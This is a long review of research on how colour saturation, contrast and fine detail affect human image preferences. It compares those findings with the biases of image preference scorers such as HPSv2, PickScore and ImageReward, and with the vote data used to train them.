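Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2023), in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, tested whether the effect of colour depends on what a picture shows. They used 200 pleasant photographs, such as landscapes and romantic couples, and 200 unpleasant ones, such as dangerous animals and bloody fights. In each of three experiments, 33 participants saw two versions of every photograph, about a day apart. The photographs appeared one at a time for a second each, and participants rated each one from −100 (very unpleasant) to 100 (very pleasant).

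| Experiment | Pleasant photographs: original | Pleasant: edited | Unpleasant photographs: original | Unpleasant: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, online | 33.3 | 23.2 | −42.6 | −40.9 |
| Greyscale, laboratory | 29.5 | 22.3 | −35.4 | −34.0 |
| Saturation halved, online | 30.8 | 29.0 | −36.5 | −37.0 |

Removing colour made pleasant scenes less pleasant and unpleasant scenes slightly less unpleasant. Halving the saturation lowered the ratings of both. Lin and colleagues suggest that colour makes the content easier to grasp, which strengthens whatever feeling it produces, and that more saturated colour is also pleasant in itself. The evidence for the second claim is weak for unpleasant scenes, where the difference was less than half a point and only just significant.

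Even for pleasant scenes, halving the saturation lowered the average rating by less than two points on a 200-point scale. This small effect was consistent, and its size relative to the variation between participants implies that about four in five of them gave the originals a higher average rating. Those averages cover 200 photographs, and ratings of a single photograph vary much more, so people would not necessarily choose the more saturated version of a given photograph four times out of five. Lin and colleagues never raised saturation above its original level, so their results cover only the range in which ratings rise with saturation.

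### Colour contrast in paintings

Forced choices give larger effects. Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen (2025), in *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*, raised or lowered the colour contrast of 22 abstract paintings by 15%, 30% or 45%. They stretched or compressed the range of saturation within each hue, so the versions with more contrast were also more saturated. Forty-eight people took part online, each at one of the three strengths. They saw the original beside an edited version and had to click on the one they liked best. Another 30 made the same kind of choice in a laboratory, at 15% only.

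At every strength, people tended to choose the version with more colour contrast, whether or not it was the original. In the laboratory, they did so in 1,674 of 2,582 choices, or 65%. For the online groups, Laeng and colleagues report an effect size, phi. In a balanced experiment like this one, phi is roughly the share choosing the higher-contrast version minus the share choosing the other, so a phi of 0.24 means that about (1 + 0.24)/2, or 62%, chose the higher-contrast version. The Bradley-Terry rule converts each share into the score gap a scorer would need to predict it.

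| Change in colour contrast | Setting | Share choosing more contrast | Equivalent score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Laboratory | 65% | 0.6 |
| 15% | Online | about 62% | 0.5 |
| 30% | Online | about 72% | 0.9 |
| 45% | Online | about 75% | 1.1 |

The gap grows more slowly from 30% to 45% than at lower strengths, which could mean it is nearing a peak. The slowdown could also be chance, because different people saw each strength. People may also accept stronger colour in abstract paintings than in most images, because the paintings contain no skin or grass to look wrong.

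Many of these preferences did not depend on noticing the edit. When 28 of the online participants judged whether the two versions in a pair were identical, they detected a 15% change only about a third of the time but detected most of the larger changes.

Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, found much smaller effects despite using much larger edits. They raised the saturation of 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings by 50% to 80% in Photoshop. 72 psychology students (the laypeople) and 75 students of art history or design (the experts) rated one picture at a time from 0 to 100, first after seeing it for a tenth of a second and later with unlimited time.

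Laypeople's average liking rose from 46.5 for the originals to 49.4 for the saturated versions. Experts' liking fell from 49.8 to 49.2, which was not a significant change. However, experts' confusion rose from 1.80 to 2.05 on a five-point scale, while laypeople's barely changed. Both groups found the saturated versions more surprising.

The difference between the groups would probably be larger with more experienced experts. The experts here were students, who could name an average of 6.5 painters in one minute, compared with 4.5 for the psychology students. Reymond and colleagues also chose paintings with muted colours so that the extra saturation would not look artificial. That choice favours the saturated versions, but laypeople still liked them only three points more.

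### Choosing between two pictures and rating one

These two results suggest that people respond more strongly to vividness when they see two versions together. The edits and the paintings differed, but a rough calculation indicates the size of the discrepancy. If a layperson's rating of the same picture varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average advantage of three points would put the saturated version ahead about 58% of the time. Laeng and colleagues found 62% to 65% for an edit so slight that people usually missed it.

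They also compared the two methods directly, using shifted hues instead of their contrast edits. In the laboratory, 31 people rated the 22 paintings, and three versions of each with all the hues rotated, one at a time on a seven-point scale. The originals averaged 4.42 and the three sets of altered versions 4.29, 4.38 and 4.60. The differences were not significant, and pupil size, a measure of arousal, did not differ either. Two months later, 20 of the same people saw all four versions of each painting together and picked a favourite. They chose the original nearly twice as often as any one of the altered versions.

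Rotating the hues had lowered the paintings' colour contrast, and people tended to choose higher-contrast versions more often. Laeng and colleagues suggest that contrast may simply attract attention. In the laboratory experiment on contrast, people looked longer and more often at the higher-contrast version. Someone who has to choose but has no real preference may pick the version that stands out.

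The opposing view is that comparison is more sensitive than rating, because small differences in liking are easy to miss when each rating comes from memory and the scale is coarse. Laeng and colleagues reply that a rating is the direct measure of liking, and that an earlier study with a six-point scale did detect a dislike of rotated colours. But that result also shows that the preference can appear in ratings. The experiment cannot settle the question because the ratings were made in a laboratory and the choices on home computers, two months apart, and fewer people made the choices.

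Ratings of unedited scenes shown one at a time fit the pattern of weak effects. Kardan, Demiralp and colleagues (2015), in *Is the preference of natural versus man-made scenes driven by bottom–up processing*, showed 52 people 307 photographs, ranging from wilderness to city streets, for a second each. Once they had accounted for nine other visual properties, average saturation did not predict liking, but a mixture of strong and weak colours within a picture predicted higher liking. The scenes differed in content, which could easily have hidden a modest effect of saturation.

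This matters for preference scorers, which learn from comparisons but score each picture on its own. A scorer could predict side-by-side choices perfectly and still overstate how much colour matters to someone who sees only one picture, as most readers of an illustrated web page do. An aesthetic predictor trained on ratings of individual pictures should be less prone to this error, although other flaws in its training data could outweigh the advantage.

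### Contrast, sharpness and framing

Brightness contrast seems to affect preference much as colour does. Kuijsters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred black-and-white photographs with more contrast than the originals, even though they realised that the result looked somewhat unnatural. Across Kardan and colleagues' different scenes, however, neither the spread of brightness nor the density of edges, a measure of fine detail, predicted liking.

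Most of the evidence on sharpness comes from experiments that degrade pictures. Tinio, Leder and Strasser (2011), in *Image Quality and the Aesthetic Judgment of Photographs*, reduced contrast, reduced sharpness and added grain, separately and together. The more of these degradations a photograph had, the less people liked it, and the size of the effect depended on whether the scene was natural or built. Fedorovskaya and de Ridder analysed five people's quality ratings of 126 pictures and found that sharper edges were associated with higher ratings for all five.

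Neither result shows whether people would like an already sharp photograph to be sharper. But the results suggest that PickScore's and HPSv2's higher scores for blurred faces are errors, unless faces are a special case.

None of these experiments moved the subject within the frame. Sheng and colleagues compared crops, but cropping also changes the subject's size and removes part of the background, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of centring.

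There is more evidence on faces, but it mainly concerns attention. *Visual Features, Aesthetic Judgments, and Modulating Factors* (Tinio, 2010) summarises eye-tracking experiments in which people looked longer at attractive faces in real-world scenes than at less attractive ones. The effect varied with the viewing situation. Looking time alone cannot show that viewers like a picture more, but if longer looks influence forced choices, as Laeng and colleagues propose, an attractive face could win a picture votes in the same way as strong colour.

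### Differences between cultures and individuals

In *Swipes and Saves*, a review of research relevant to mobile phone photographs, Leder, Hakala and colleagues (2022) conclude that people across cultures tend to associate brightness with positive things. They also report that people often prefer the more saturated of two versions of an image, unless it looks unnatural or kitsch. Preferences for particular hues vary more, because they depend partly on what people associate with each colour.

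*Effects of visual diet on colour discrimination and preference* (Skelton, Maule and colleagues, 2024) compared colour preferences among 19 people in Sussex, England, and two groups of Chachi, an indigenous people of Ecuador: 24 who had moved to the capital, Quito, and 29 who lived in the rainforest. Participants viewed abstract patterns of overlapping rectangles, each in shades of two complementary hues. The Sussex group tended to prefer patterns of greenish blue and orange and to like green and magenta least, while the Quito group liked green and magenta best. The rainforest group had no clear preference.

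Ancestry alone cannot explain these results, since both Ecuadorian groups were Chachi. The rainforest group's lack of preference may partly reflect the method, because they rated patterns one at a time while the other two groups ranked them side by side. The Quito result complicates the idea that people like natural colours. Skelton and colleagues photographed the places where the three groups lived, and the hue pairs that the Quito group liked best tended to be the least saturated in those photographs.

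The patterns had roughly equal colour contrast, so the experiment compared combinations of hues, not degrees of vividness. It doesn't show that cultures differ in how much saturation they like, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from students in Los Angeles, Oslo and Basel.

People within one group can also have opposite preferences. Fedorovskaya and de Ridder describe an experiment in which viewers rated the visual harmony of 34 coarsely pixelated pictures. As the contrast at edges increased, one viewer's ratings fell while another's rose. Edge contrast accounted for at least 60% of the variation in each viewer's ratings, but averaging the two sets would have made the relationship disappear.

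### How a scorer that matched these viewers would behave

If a reward model matched these viewers' preferences, its score for an ordinary photograph would rise as saturation increased, level off at a saturation slightly above the original's, and then fall. The peak would come later for a muted painting and earlier for a portrait that was already vivid. The model would therefore need to recognise what the picture shows, and even a small fixed bonus for each increase in saturation would be wrong. Shifting the hues of a natural scene would lower the score from the start.

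How strongly a scorer should respond depends on the kind of judgment it is meant to predict. For side-by-side choices between abstract paintings, a 15% increase in colour contrast should raise the score by about 0.5 to 0.6 points on a Bradley-Terry scale such as PickScore's. The figure should probably be smaller for pictures that people see one at a time. The saturation test in *Guidance Matters* did not measure effect sizes, so it cannot show whether HPSv2 or ImageReward exceeds these amounts.

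A scorer that gives each picture the same score for every viewer cannot match viewers who disagree. Suppose half of viewers choose the more vivid of two pictures 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. The vivid picture wins 60% of choices overall, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.4. The correct gap would be 1.4 for the first group and −0.4 for the second, so a scorer that matches the average would understate the first group's preference and reverse the second's. The average also depends on the mix of viewers. If the first group were three times as large as the second, the vivid picture would win 70% of choices and the gap would double to 0.8.

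## What the voting data used to train scorers contain

A preference scorer may favour colourful images because the people who supplied its training data did. HPSv2 was trained on HPDv2, PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, and ImageReward on rankings that its developers commissioned. These datasets differ in their voters, the instructions given and the images compared, so colour may have had more influence on votes in some than in others.

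### How the developers collected the votes

| | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 50 hired annotators | 4,375 users of a web application | Trained annotators from a contractor |
| Main instruction | Aesthetic appeal, then fit to the prompt | Personal preference | Fidelity and harmlessness, then fit to the prompt |
| Images in a pair | Always from two different sources | From the same generator or different ones, at varied guidance scales | From Stable Diffusion |
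| Prompts | Rewritten without most style and quality terms | As users typed them | As users typed them |

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, describe the HPDv2 annotators as average people with no special training in art. The annotators were instructed to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". They had to put appeal and fidelity ahead of fit to the prompt, and to rank badly distorted or blurred images lower even when those images fitted the prompt better. Fit to the prompt decided the ranking only when images had similar appeal.

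Most of the prompts came from users of image generators, but ChatGPT rewrote them to remove terms for resolution, sharpness, light and image quality. Annotators therefore seldom saw a prompt that asked for a particular look, so any preference for vivid images in their rankings probably came from the annotators themselves. The training images came from CogView2, DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, with real photographs in some groups. The four images in each group came from different sources, so every comparison was also a comparison between sources.

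Pick-a-Pic's voters were volunteers whom Kirstain and colleagues reached through social media. Voters were asked to click "the image you personally prefer", according to Mannering and colleagues. Some users asked for a certain look in their prompts, with terms such as "colorful" or "8k uhd", so they may have voted for a vivid image just because it matched the prompt.

After each vote, the application kept the chosen image and replaced the other one, so an image that beat five others in a row has five wins in the data. Popular prompts are also overrepresented. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with more than 50 repeats account for 34.9% of the votes but 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues gave votes on common prompts less weight when they trained PickScore. A later version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026), a study of training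 methods for fast generators.

Xu and colleagues took both the prompts and the images in the ImageReward data from DiffusionDB, a public collection of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion. The fidelity rating mainly measured whether objects and bodies were depicted correctly, such as Spider-Man having only two legs, but the top mark also required a "beautiful and coordinated" picture.

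Xu and colleagues found that images generally received higher ratings when phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed" made up more of the prompt. ImageReward learns from comparisons between images for the same prompt, so the phrases are the same for every image compared, and this pattern doesn't necessarily teach it to favour a detailed look.

The wording of the instructions could affect votes on colour, as it may have affected votes on faces. Of the five preference scorers Mannering and colleagues tested, ImageReward had the weakest correlation with facial attractiveness, at 0.30, and they suggest that its annotators' focus on fidelity may be the reason. But instructions seem to have made little difference for saturation. In *Guidance Matters*, ImageReward favoured saturated photographs about as consistently as HPSv2 did, although only HPSv2's annotators were told to put aesthetic appeal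 first. Instructions are also a poor guide to what a scorer learns about blur. HPDv2's guidelines penalised it, yet HPSv2 gave higher scores to blurred faces in Mingyang Xu's experiment.

### How often raters agreed

Ten annotators ranked each group of images in HPDv2's test set. Overall agreement between two annotators was 78.1%, but this figure combines easy and hard comparisons. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. For pairs of sources that also supplied the training images, agreement ranged from 62.1% to 71.0%, close to the 65.3% between annotators in the ImageReward data. Pick-a-Pic has no equivalent figure, but outside annotators predicted its users' choices with 68.0% success, on a measure where guessing scores 56.8%.

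Agreement of 65% is not the same as a 65–35 split of opinion. If a share p of raters prefers one of two images, two raters chosen at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.65 when p is about 0.77, so raters split roughly 77 to 23 on a typical pair. Even a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match an individual rater's choice at most about 77% of the time.

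In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues note that most preference scorers reach at most 65% to 70% accuracy on votes held back from training. They question whether the votes contain a learnable signal about fit to the prompt. The limit of 77% makes those accuracies look less poor, but it doesn't show which image properties the scorers use.

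Colour can affect votes when two images are closely matched. A 77–23 split corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.2. In Laeng and colleagues' study, participants' choices between paintings implied that a 15% increase in colour contrast raised a painting's score by 0.5 to 0.6. If annotators respond to generated images in the same way, a modest difference in colour could offset almost half of the typical preferred image's advantage.

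HPDv2's training data also depend heavily on a few people's tastes. Only one annotator ranked each training group, and annotators contributed an average of about 12,900 of the 645,090 resulting comparisons each, compared with about 133 votes per user in Pick-a-Pic. An annotator with an unusually strong liking for vivid colour would therefore affect about 2% of HPDv2's training comparisons, while a typical Pick-a-Pic user would have almost no effect on that dataset.

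### Colour in winning and losing images

Yuan and colleagues examined the training data of HPSv2 and PickScore to find out why the two scorers seem to have opposite preferences. They sampled 1,000 preference pairs from each dataset and had GPT-4 score the images for brightness, composition and colour.

| Dataset | Property | Average for winners | Average for losers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | Brightness | 40.64 | 39.24 | +1.41 |
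| HPDv2 | Composition | 45.21 | 41.56 | +3.65 |
| HPDv2 | Colour | 42.34 | 38.27 | +4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Brightness | 42.42 | 42.42 | +0.01 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Composition | 46.14 | 45.90 | +0.25 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Colour | 43.94 | 44.14 | −0.19 |

In HPDv2, winning images scored higher than losing ones on all three properties, with the largest difference in colour. In Pick-a-Pic, winners and losers scored almost the same. A scorer trained on HPDv2 could therefore predict more votes correctly by favouring bright, colourful and elaborate images, while one trained on Pick-a-Pic would gain almost nothing from doing so.

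The two scorers' similar training makes this explanation more plausible. Both started from CLIP-H and had the same number of training steps, the same batch size and nearly the same learning rate. They differ mainly in the votes used to train them, so something in the votes, though not necessarily colour, probably accounts for most of the difference in which images they score highly.

The LAION aesthetic predictor gives separate evidence that the datasets differ. It was 76.8% accurate on HPDv2's test set but 56.8% accurate on Pick-a-Pic, the same as guessing. Appearance, at least as this predictor measures it, therefore predicts winners much better in HPDv2, although part of the gap comes from the weak generators in HPDv2's test set.

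Yuan and colleagues give no margins of error for the gaps. If the difference between the two images in a pair has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap over 1,000 pairs is 20/√1000, or 0.63. A gap would then need to exceed about 1.24 to be statistically significant. HPDv2's gaps for colour and composition would be well above that threshold, and its brightness gap only just above it. Pick-a-Pic's gaps would all be well below it, so the −0.19 for colour is not evidence that its users disliked vivid images.

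A larger problem is that a high colour score from GPT-4 could indicate strong colours or merely pleasing ones. GPT-4 might also score a generally better image higher on everything, which would produce gaps on all three properties even if the winners were no more saturated. That would explain why brightness, the property least like a judgment of quality, has the smallest gap in HPDv2. Yuan and colleagues repeated some of their other ratings with a second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, but not this comparison. Computing saturation and the colourfulness index directly from the pixels would avoid the problem.

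### How a scorer can learn colour as a shortcut

Even if pixel measurements confirmed that the winning images in HPDv2 are more colourful, voters might not have chosen them for their colour. Each pair contains images from two different sources. If the better generators also tend to produce more vivid images, vivid images will win more often even when voters care only about quality. The scorer can then use colour as a shortcut, a property that helps predict votes without being the reason for them.

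In a hypothetical set of 1,000 image pairs, one image in each pair is more vivid. The vivid image is better made in 800 pairs, and the duller image is better made in the other 200. If voters ignore colour and pick the better-made image 75% of the time, the vivid image wins 800 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.25 = 650 times, or 65%.

Colour would not help a scorer that could always recognise the better-made image. Real scorers make mistakes, so suppose this one is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the better-made image is the vivid one.

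| Image that looks better made to the scorer | Pairs | Pairs in which the vivid image is better made | Wins for the vivid image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vivid one | 680 | 640 | 490 (72%) |
| The duller one | 320 | 160 | 160 (50%) |

When the more vivid image also looks better made, the scorer's most accurate forecast is that 72% of voters will choose it, which requires a score gap of 0.95. When the duller image looks better made, the most accurate forecast is an even split, which requires a gap of zero. The scorer can produce both forecasts by adding about 0.47 to the score of the more vivid image and the same amount to the score of the one that looks better made. In the first row of the table, one image receives both amounts, so the gap is 0.95, while in the second row each image receives one, so the gap is zero.

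The voters in this example are indifferent to colour, but the scorer has learned to give vivid images higher scores. If an experimenter makes a copy of an image that is more vivid but otherwise identical, the scorer will predict that 62% of people prefer the copy, when the real split would be 50–50. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not remove this error, because scoring vivid images higher improves the scorer's predictions on pairs like those in the voting data.

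The same reasoning complicates the explanation for PickScore, because a colour gap near zero would ordinarily train a scorer to ignore colour, not to penalise it. PickScore may in fact come close to ignoring colour. The evidence that it favours muted images comes largely from inpainting models trained with it, and GPT-4 rated those models against models trained on other scorers' choices, not against the original models without this training. Compared with HPSv2, even a scorer that ignored colour could seem to favour dull colours.

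The lack of a gap could also hide a real dislike of vividness. Suppose the vivid images in the example win exactly half of the 1,000 pairs, even though they are the better-made image in 800. Suppose also that being better made is still worth 1.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale, as it was when voters chose the better-made image 75% of the time. Voters must then be penalising vividness by about 0.73, so only about a third of them would choose the more vivid of two equally well-made images. A scorer that recognised quality perfectly would learn this penalty even though the data have no overall colour gap. Whether Pick-a-Pic is like this depends on whether its better-made images are also more vivid, which can't be worked out from GPT-4's average scores.

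### Votes that would separate taste from coincidence

Pick-a-Pic includes some pairs in which both images came from the same generator, which rules out differences between generators as an explanation for the votes. Kirstain and colleagues found that images made by an early version of Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 9 usually beat those it made at a scale of 3. Higher scales tend to give more vivid images, which they say people typically prefer. But higher scales also make images match the prompt more closely, so it is unclear from the votes how much of the advantage came from colour.

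This result seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' sample, which showed no colour gap. Both could be correct, because few of the sampled pairs may have included one image made at a very low scale and another made at a high one, and many contained images from different generators. People may also stop preferring higher scales once the colours become too strong, as viewers did with highly saturated photographs in several laboratory experiments.

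The ImageReward data offer another partial check, since all the images come from Stable Diffusion. ImageReward still tended to favour more saturated photographs, so differences between families of generators can't fully explain that tendency. But the people who made the DiffusionDB images may have used different versions or settings, and even two images made in the same way can differ in colour and quality.

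A statistical model could use pairs from different generators as well. For image i from generator A and image j from generator B, it would estimate

ln(P(i wins) / P(j wins)) = q_A − q_B + b(c_i − c_j)

Here q_A and q_B measure how well each generator's images do in general, c is an image's saturation or colourfulness, and b is the advantage of being more colourful after accounting for q_A and q_B. If b were close to zero in HPDv2, the colour gap would mostly reflect which generators made the vivid images. A clearly positive b would suggest that voters liked colour, but it could still partly reflect quality differences between images from the same generator.

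Training a new scorer only on pairs with similar colour would help show whether the preference for saturation comes from the votes or from CLIP's original training, because these pairs give the scorer little opportunity to learn a colour preference from the votes. If its score still rose when an experimenter increased a picture's saturation, the preference would probably come from CLIP's training. If the score no longer rose, the votes would be the likely source, but the experiment would not show whether the voters had liked colour or the scorer had learned a shortcut.

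The most direct way to test whether a scorer's preference for saturation came from people is to show annotators two copies of the same generated image, under the instructions used for HPDv2 or Pick-a-Pic. The copies would differ only in saturation and any damage done by the edit. If the scorer consistently favoured the more saturated copy but the annotators' votes split near 50–50, that would point to a shortcut. A clear majority of votes for the more saturated copy would show that at least part of the scorer's preference came from people.

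Much of the data needed for the statistical model already exists for HPDv2. Wu and colleagues plotted the distribution of brightness and colour for each source in the test set, and the test set's 153,000 comparisons include ten annotators' rankings of every group of images. Linking each image's colour to those rankings would give an estimate of b without new votes.

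## Do scorers reward fine detail or penalise it?

Studies disagree about detail as sharply as they do about colour, sometimes for the same scorer. Yuan and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours complex compositions with rich details, while PickScore favours simple ones with few details. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all score richly detailed pictures too low. Other researchers, mostly those who train generators against a scorer, report that scorers prefer smooth, glossy surfaces.

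In Yuan and colleagues' inpainting experiments, GPT-4 rated the composition of pictures from the BrushNet model at 82.98 after training with HPSv2 and 75.02 after training with PickScore. The ratings for a second model, FLUX.1 Fill, were much closer, at 74.55 and 73.51. Because GPT-4 rated composition rather than detail, the claim about detail rests mainly on the researchers' inspection of the pictures.

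### Why a similarity score might penalise detail

Ba and colleagues start from the fact that a prompt describes only part of a picture. "A cat on a chair" leaves out the light, the wallpaper and the pattern of the fur. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t and the part the text doesn't cover:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

They then approximate CLIP's similarity score as

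CLIP(v,t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

The numerator includes only the information the picture shares with the prompt, but the denominator grows with all the information in the picture. Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain picture conveys 8 of them and adds 8 of its own, so it scores 8/√(10 × 16) = 0.63. A more detailed picture conveys 9 and adds 18, so it scores only 9/√(10 × 27) = 0.55, even though it expresses more of the prompt.

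On this account, improving a weak generator raises its scores because its pictures start to show what the prompt describes. A strong generator's pictures already do, so further detail mostly increases the denominator.

The formula is an analogy, since CLIP computes an angle between vectors, not a ratio of information. Ba and colleagues also argue that CLIP's training leaves its networks with only the visual information needed to match pictures with texts. If that were strictly true, details that no caption mentions would not reach the image vector, so they could not lower the score. The argument for a penalty therefore works best for additions that captions sometimes mention, such as another object, a background or a style. It gives little reason to expect a penalty for skin pores or film grain.

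### Scores for pictures from longer prompts

To test the prediction, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts from DiffusionDB and COCO and had language models refine them by adding descriptions of style and detail. Six generators made pictures from both the short and the refined prompts. The table shows how the average score changed from short to refined prompts. CLIP and HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100 to match PickScore's scale.

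| Generator | CLIP similarity | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −2.7 | −0.29 | −0.3 | −0.27 | +0.29 |
| SDXL | −2.9 | −0.06 | −0.1 | −0.03 | +0.41 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | −1.4 | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.04 | +0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | −2.2 | −0.10 | −0.1 | −0.08 | +0.30 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −1.4 | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.08 | +0.25 |
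| FLUX.1-dev | −0.7 | −0.12 | −0.1 | −0.02 | +0.20 |

Every scorer that uses the prompt gave the refined pictures lower average scores, for all six generators. Most of the drops were small for the preference scorers, however. For the five newer generators, none of their drops exceeded 0.12, which corresponds under the Bradley-Terry rule to a forecast that 47% of people would choose the refined picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the forecast fell to about 43%.

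PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP, yet its drops are between 6 and 64 times smaller than CLIP's. Part of this difference arises because CLIP's scores are more spread out. Its averages for the short prompts also vary about two and a half times as much between generators as PickScore's do. Even so, training on human choices seems to have removed most of the penalty that the similarity argument predicts.

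Ba and colleagues did not collect votes on which of these pictures people prefer, so it is unclear whether the remaining drop is an error. The refined prompts also changed style and lighting, so some users might have found the results further from what they wanted. Ba and colleagues treat the LAION predictor's higher scores as confirming that the refined pictures contain more visual information, but that predictor estimates appeal, not the amount of detail.

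In a second test, the preference scorers usually gave the richer picture a higher score. Ba and colleagues took pairs of winning and losing images from Pick-a-Pic and added a third image, made by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from a refined prompt. PickScore ranked this image above the Pick-a-Pic winner 75.4% of the time, HPSv2 71.6% and ImageReward 58.0%, compared with 52.8% for plain CLIP. The researchers had labelled the third image the best by construction, so they counted every other outcome as a mistake. The third image came from a newer generator than the Pick-a-Pic images, which probably improved its scores for reasons unrelated to detail.

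### The ICT and HP scores

Ba and colleagues propose two replacement scores. The Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score is meant to measure how much of the prompt's information the picture contains:

ICT(v,t) = I(v;t) / I(t)

In the earlier example, the plain picture would score 0.8 and the richer one 0.9. Extra content does not lower the score because the denominator depends only on the prompt.

Nobody can compute these quantities directly, so the researchers trained a CLIP-H model to predict labels that they had constructed. A picture made from a refined prompt gets a label of 1. A Pick-a-Pic image I with prompt P gets

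min(CLIP(I,P) / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold. If θ were 0.30, a similarity of 0.24 would give a label of 0.8, and any similarity above 0.30 would give 1. The losing image's label can never exceed the winner's, and a picture paired with an unrelated prompt gets 0.

The High-Preference (HP) score uses only the image, not the prompt. It is trained to score the refined image at least 0.2 above the Pick-a-Pic winner, and the winner at least 0.2 above the loser. The product of ICT and HP is high only if the image both contains what the prompt describes and looks appealing.

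| Scorer | Ranks the human-chosen image above the rejected one | Ranks the refined image above the human-chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% |
| ICT × HP | 66.4% | 100% |

Ba and colleagues report that the combined score is about ten percentage points more accurate than PickScore on average. All of that gain comes from comparisons with the refined images. On the pairs that people voted on, the combined score is about eight points worse. One generator made all the refined images, so the perfect results may also come from a network learning to recognise that generator's look.

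A user study provides better support for HP. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to raise its pictures' HP scores, and ten annotators compared its pictures with the original model's for 300 prompts. The HP-trained model won 70.9% of the comparisons, and in a separate measurement its compressed files were about 7% larger than the original's. HP therefore seems to give higher scores to pictures that people like, although the study cannot show that the detail was the reason they liked them.

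The same researchers also trained the generator with PickScore and found that its images had more detail but distorted style and colour. This result does not fit their prediction that older scorers push strong generators towards sparse pictures, or Yuan and colleagues' description of PickScore.

### Four meanings of "detail"

Some of the disagreement arises because "detail" can mean different things. *JoLT* (Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating very large and dense pictures, calls a picture detailed only if small areas of it are full of meaningful content. It excludes repeating texture, and also sharpening, which makes a picture look more detailed without adding anything to the scene. Pixel resolution is also distinct from detail, because a high-resolution picture can show an empty sky.

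| Meaning | Example of an increase | What a scorer working at 224 pixels receives from a 1,024-pixel square picture |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | More stalls and people in a market | An object 100 pixels wide becomes 22 pixels wide |
| Texture | Visible pores, threads or grain | Only coarse patterns |
| Sharpness | Crisper edges | Strong blur, but little trace of slight blur |
| Pixel resolution | The same scene at 4,096 pixels | Almost nothing |

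These distinctions remove part of the conflict. HPSv2 gave higher scores to blurred faces in Mingyang Xu's experiment, but it can still favour intricate scenes, because a picture can contain many objects with smooth surfaces. A preference for glossy skin is also compatible with Ba and colleagues' argument, which is about content that a caption could name rather than texture. If a scorer that works at 224 pixels gives a higher score to a version with visible pores or extra resolution, it must be responding to something else that changed, such as contrast or the overall layout.

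Separating the meanings of detail doesn't settle whether HPSv2 rewards added content, as Yuan and colleagues say, or penalises it, as Ba and colleagues say. The designs of the two studies may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues used HPSv2 to choose among 16 pictures for the same prompt, so no picture contained additions from a longer prompt. In Ba and colleagues' experiment, the drop in HPSv2's score was so small for the newer generators that a modest change in the prompts could have reversed it. For PickScore, even the two sets of trained generators give opposite results, and the different meanings of detail don't explain why.

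### Dense pictures judged by people

Koroglu and colleagues collected human choices and scores for pictures with very different amounts of content. They compared JoLT with SEGA, ResDiT and DemoFusion, using the same underlying generator and final pictures of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels for all four methods. Paid online participants chose which picture was more detailed, which was more appealing and which better matched the prompt. The table shows how often they chose JoLT's picture, alongside the rates predicted by the Bradley-Terry rule from the differences in average score.

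| JoLT compared with | People: more detailed | People: more appealing | PickScore forecast | ImageReward forecast | HPSv2.1 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEGA | 77% | 68% | 58% | 56% | 98% |
| ResDiT | 76% | 71% | 60% | 55% | 96% |
| DemoFusion | 76% | 46% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

Koroglu and colleagues say that the scores do not consistently match the user study, but the two differ mainly in how strong the preference is. All three scorers rate JoLT's pictures above SEGA's and ResDiT's, as people did, but PickScore and ImageReward understate the preference and HPSv2.1 greatly overstates it. People chose JoLT over DemoFusion 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split, and only HPSv2.1 predicts a clear preference. These comparisons are approximate because the scores cover 200 prompts and the user study covers 120.

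The DemoFusion comparison also shows that people can recognise extra detail without liking a picture more. JoLT's pictures had about 2.4 times the Laplacian variance of DemoFusion's, and participants usually called them more detailed but did not find them more appealing. A scorer that added a fixed bonus for detail would wrongly favour JoLT's pictures here.

The preference scorers could not detect much of the extra content, because shrinking a picture from 4,096 to 224 pixels reduces a figure 100 pixels tall to five or six. Their scores probably depend more on layout, colour and large objects than on the small scenes that participants could examine.

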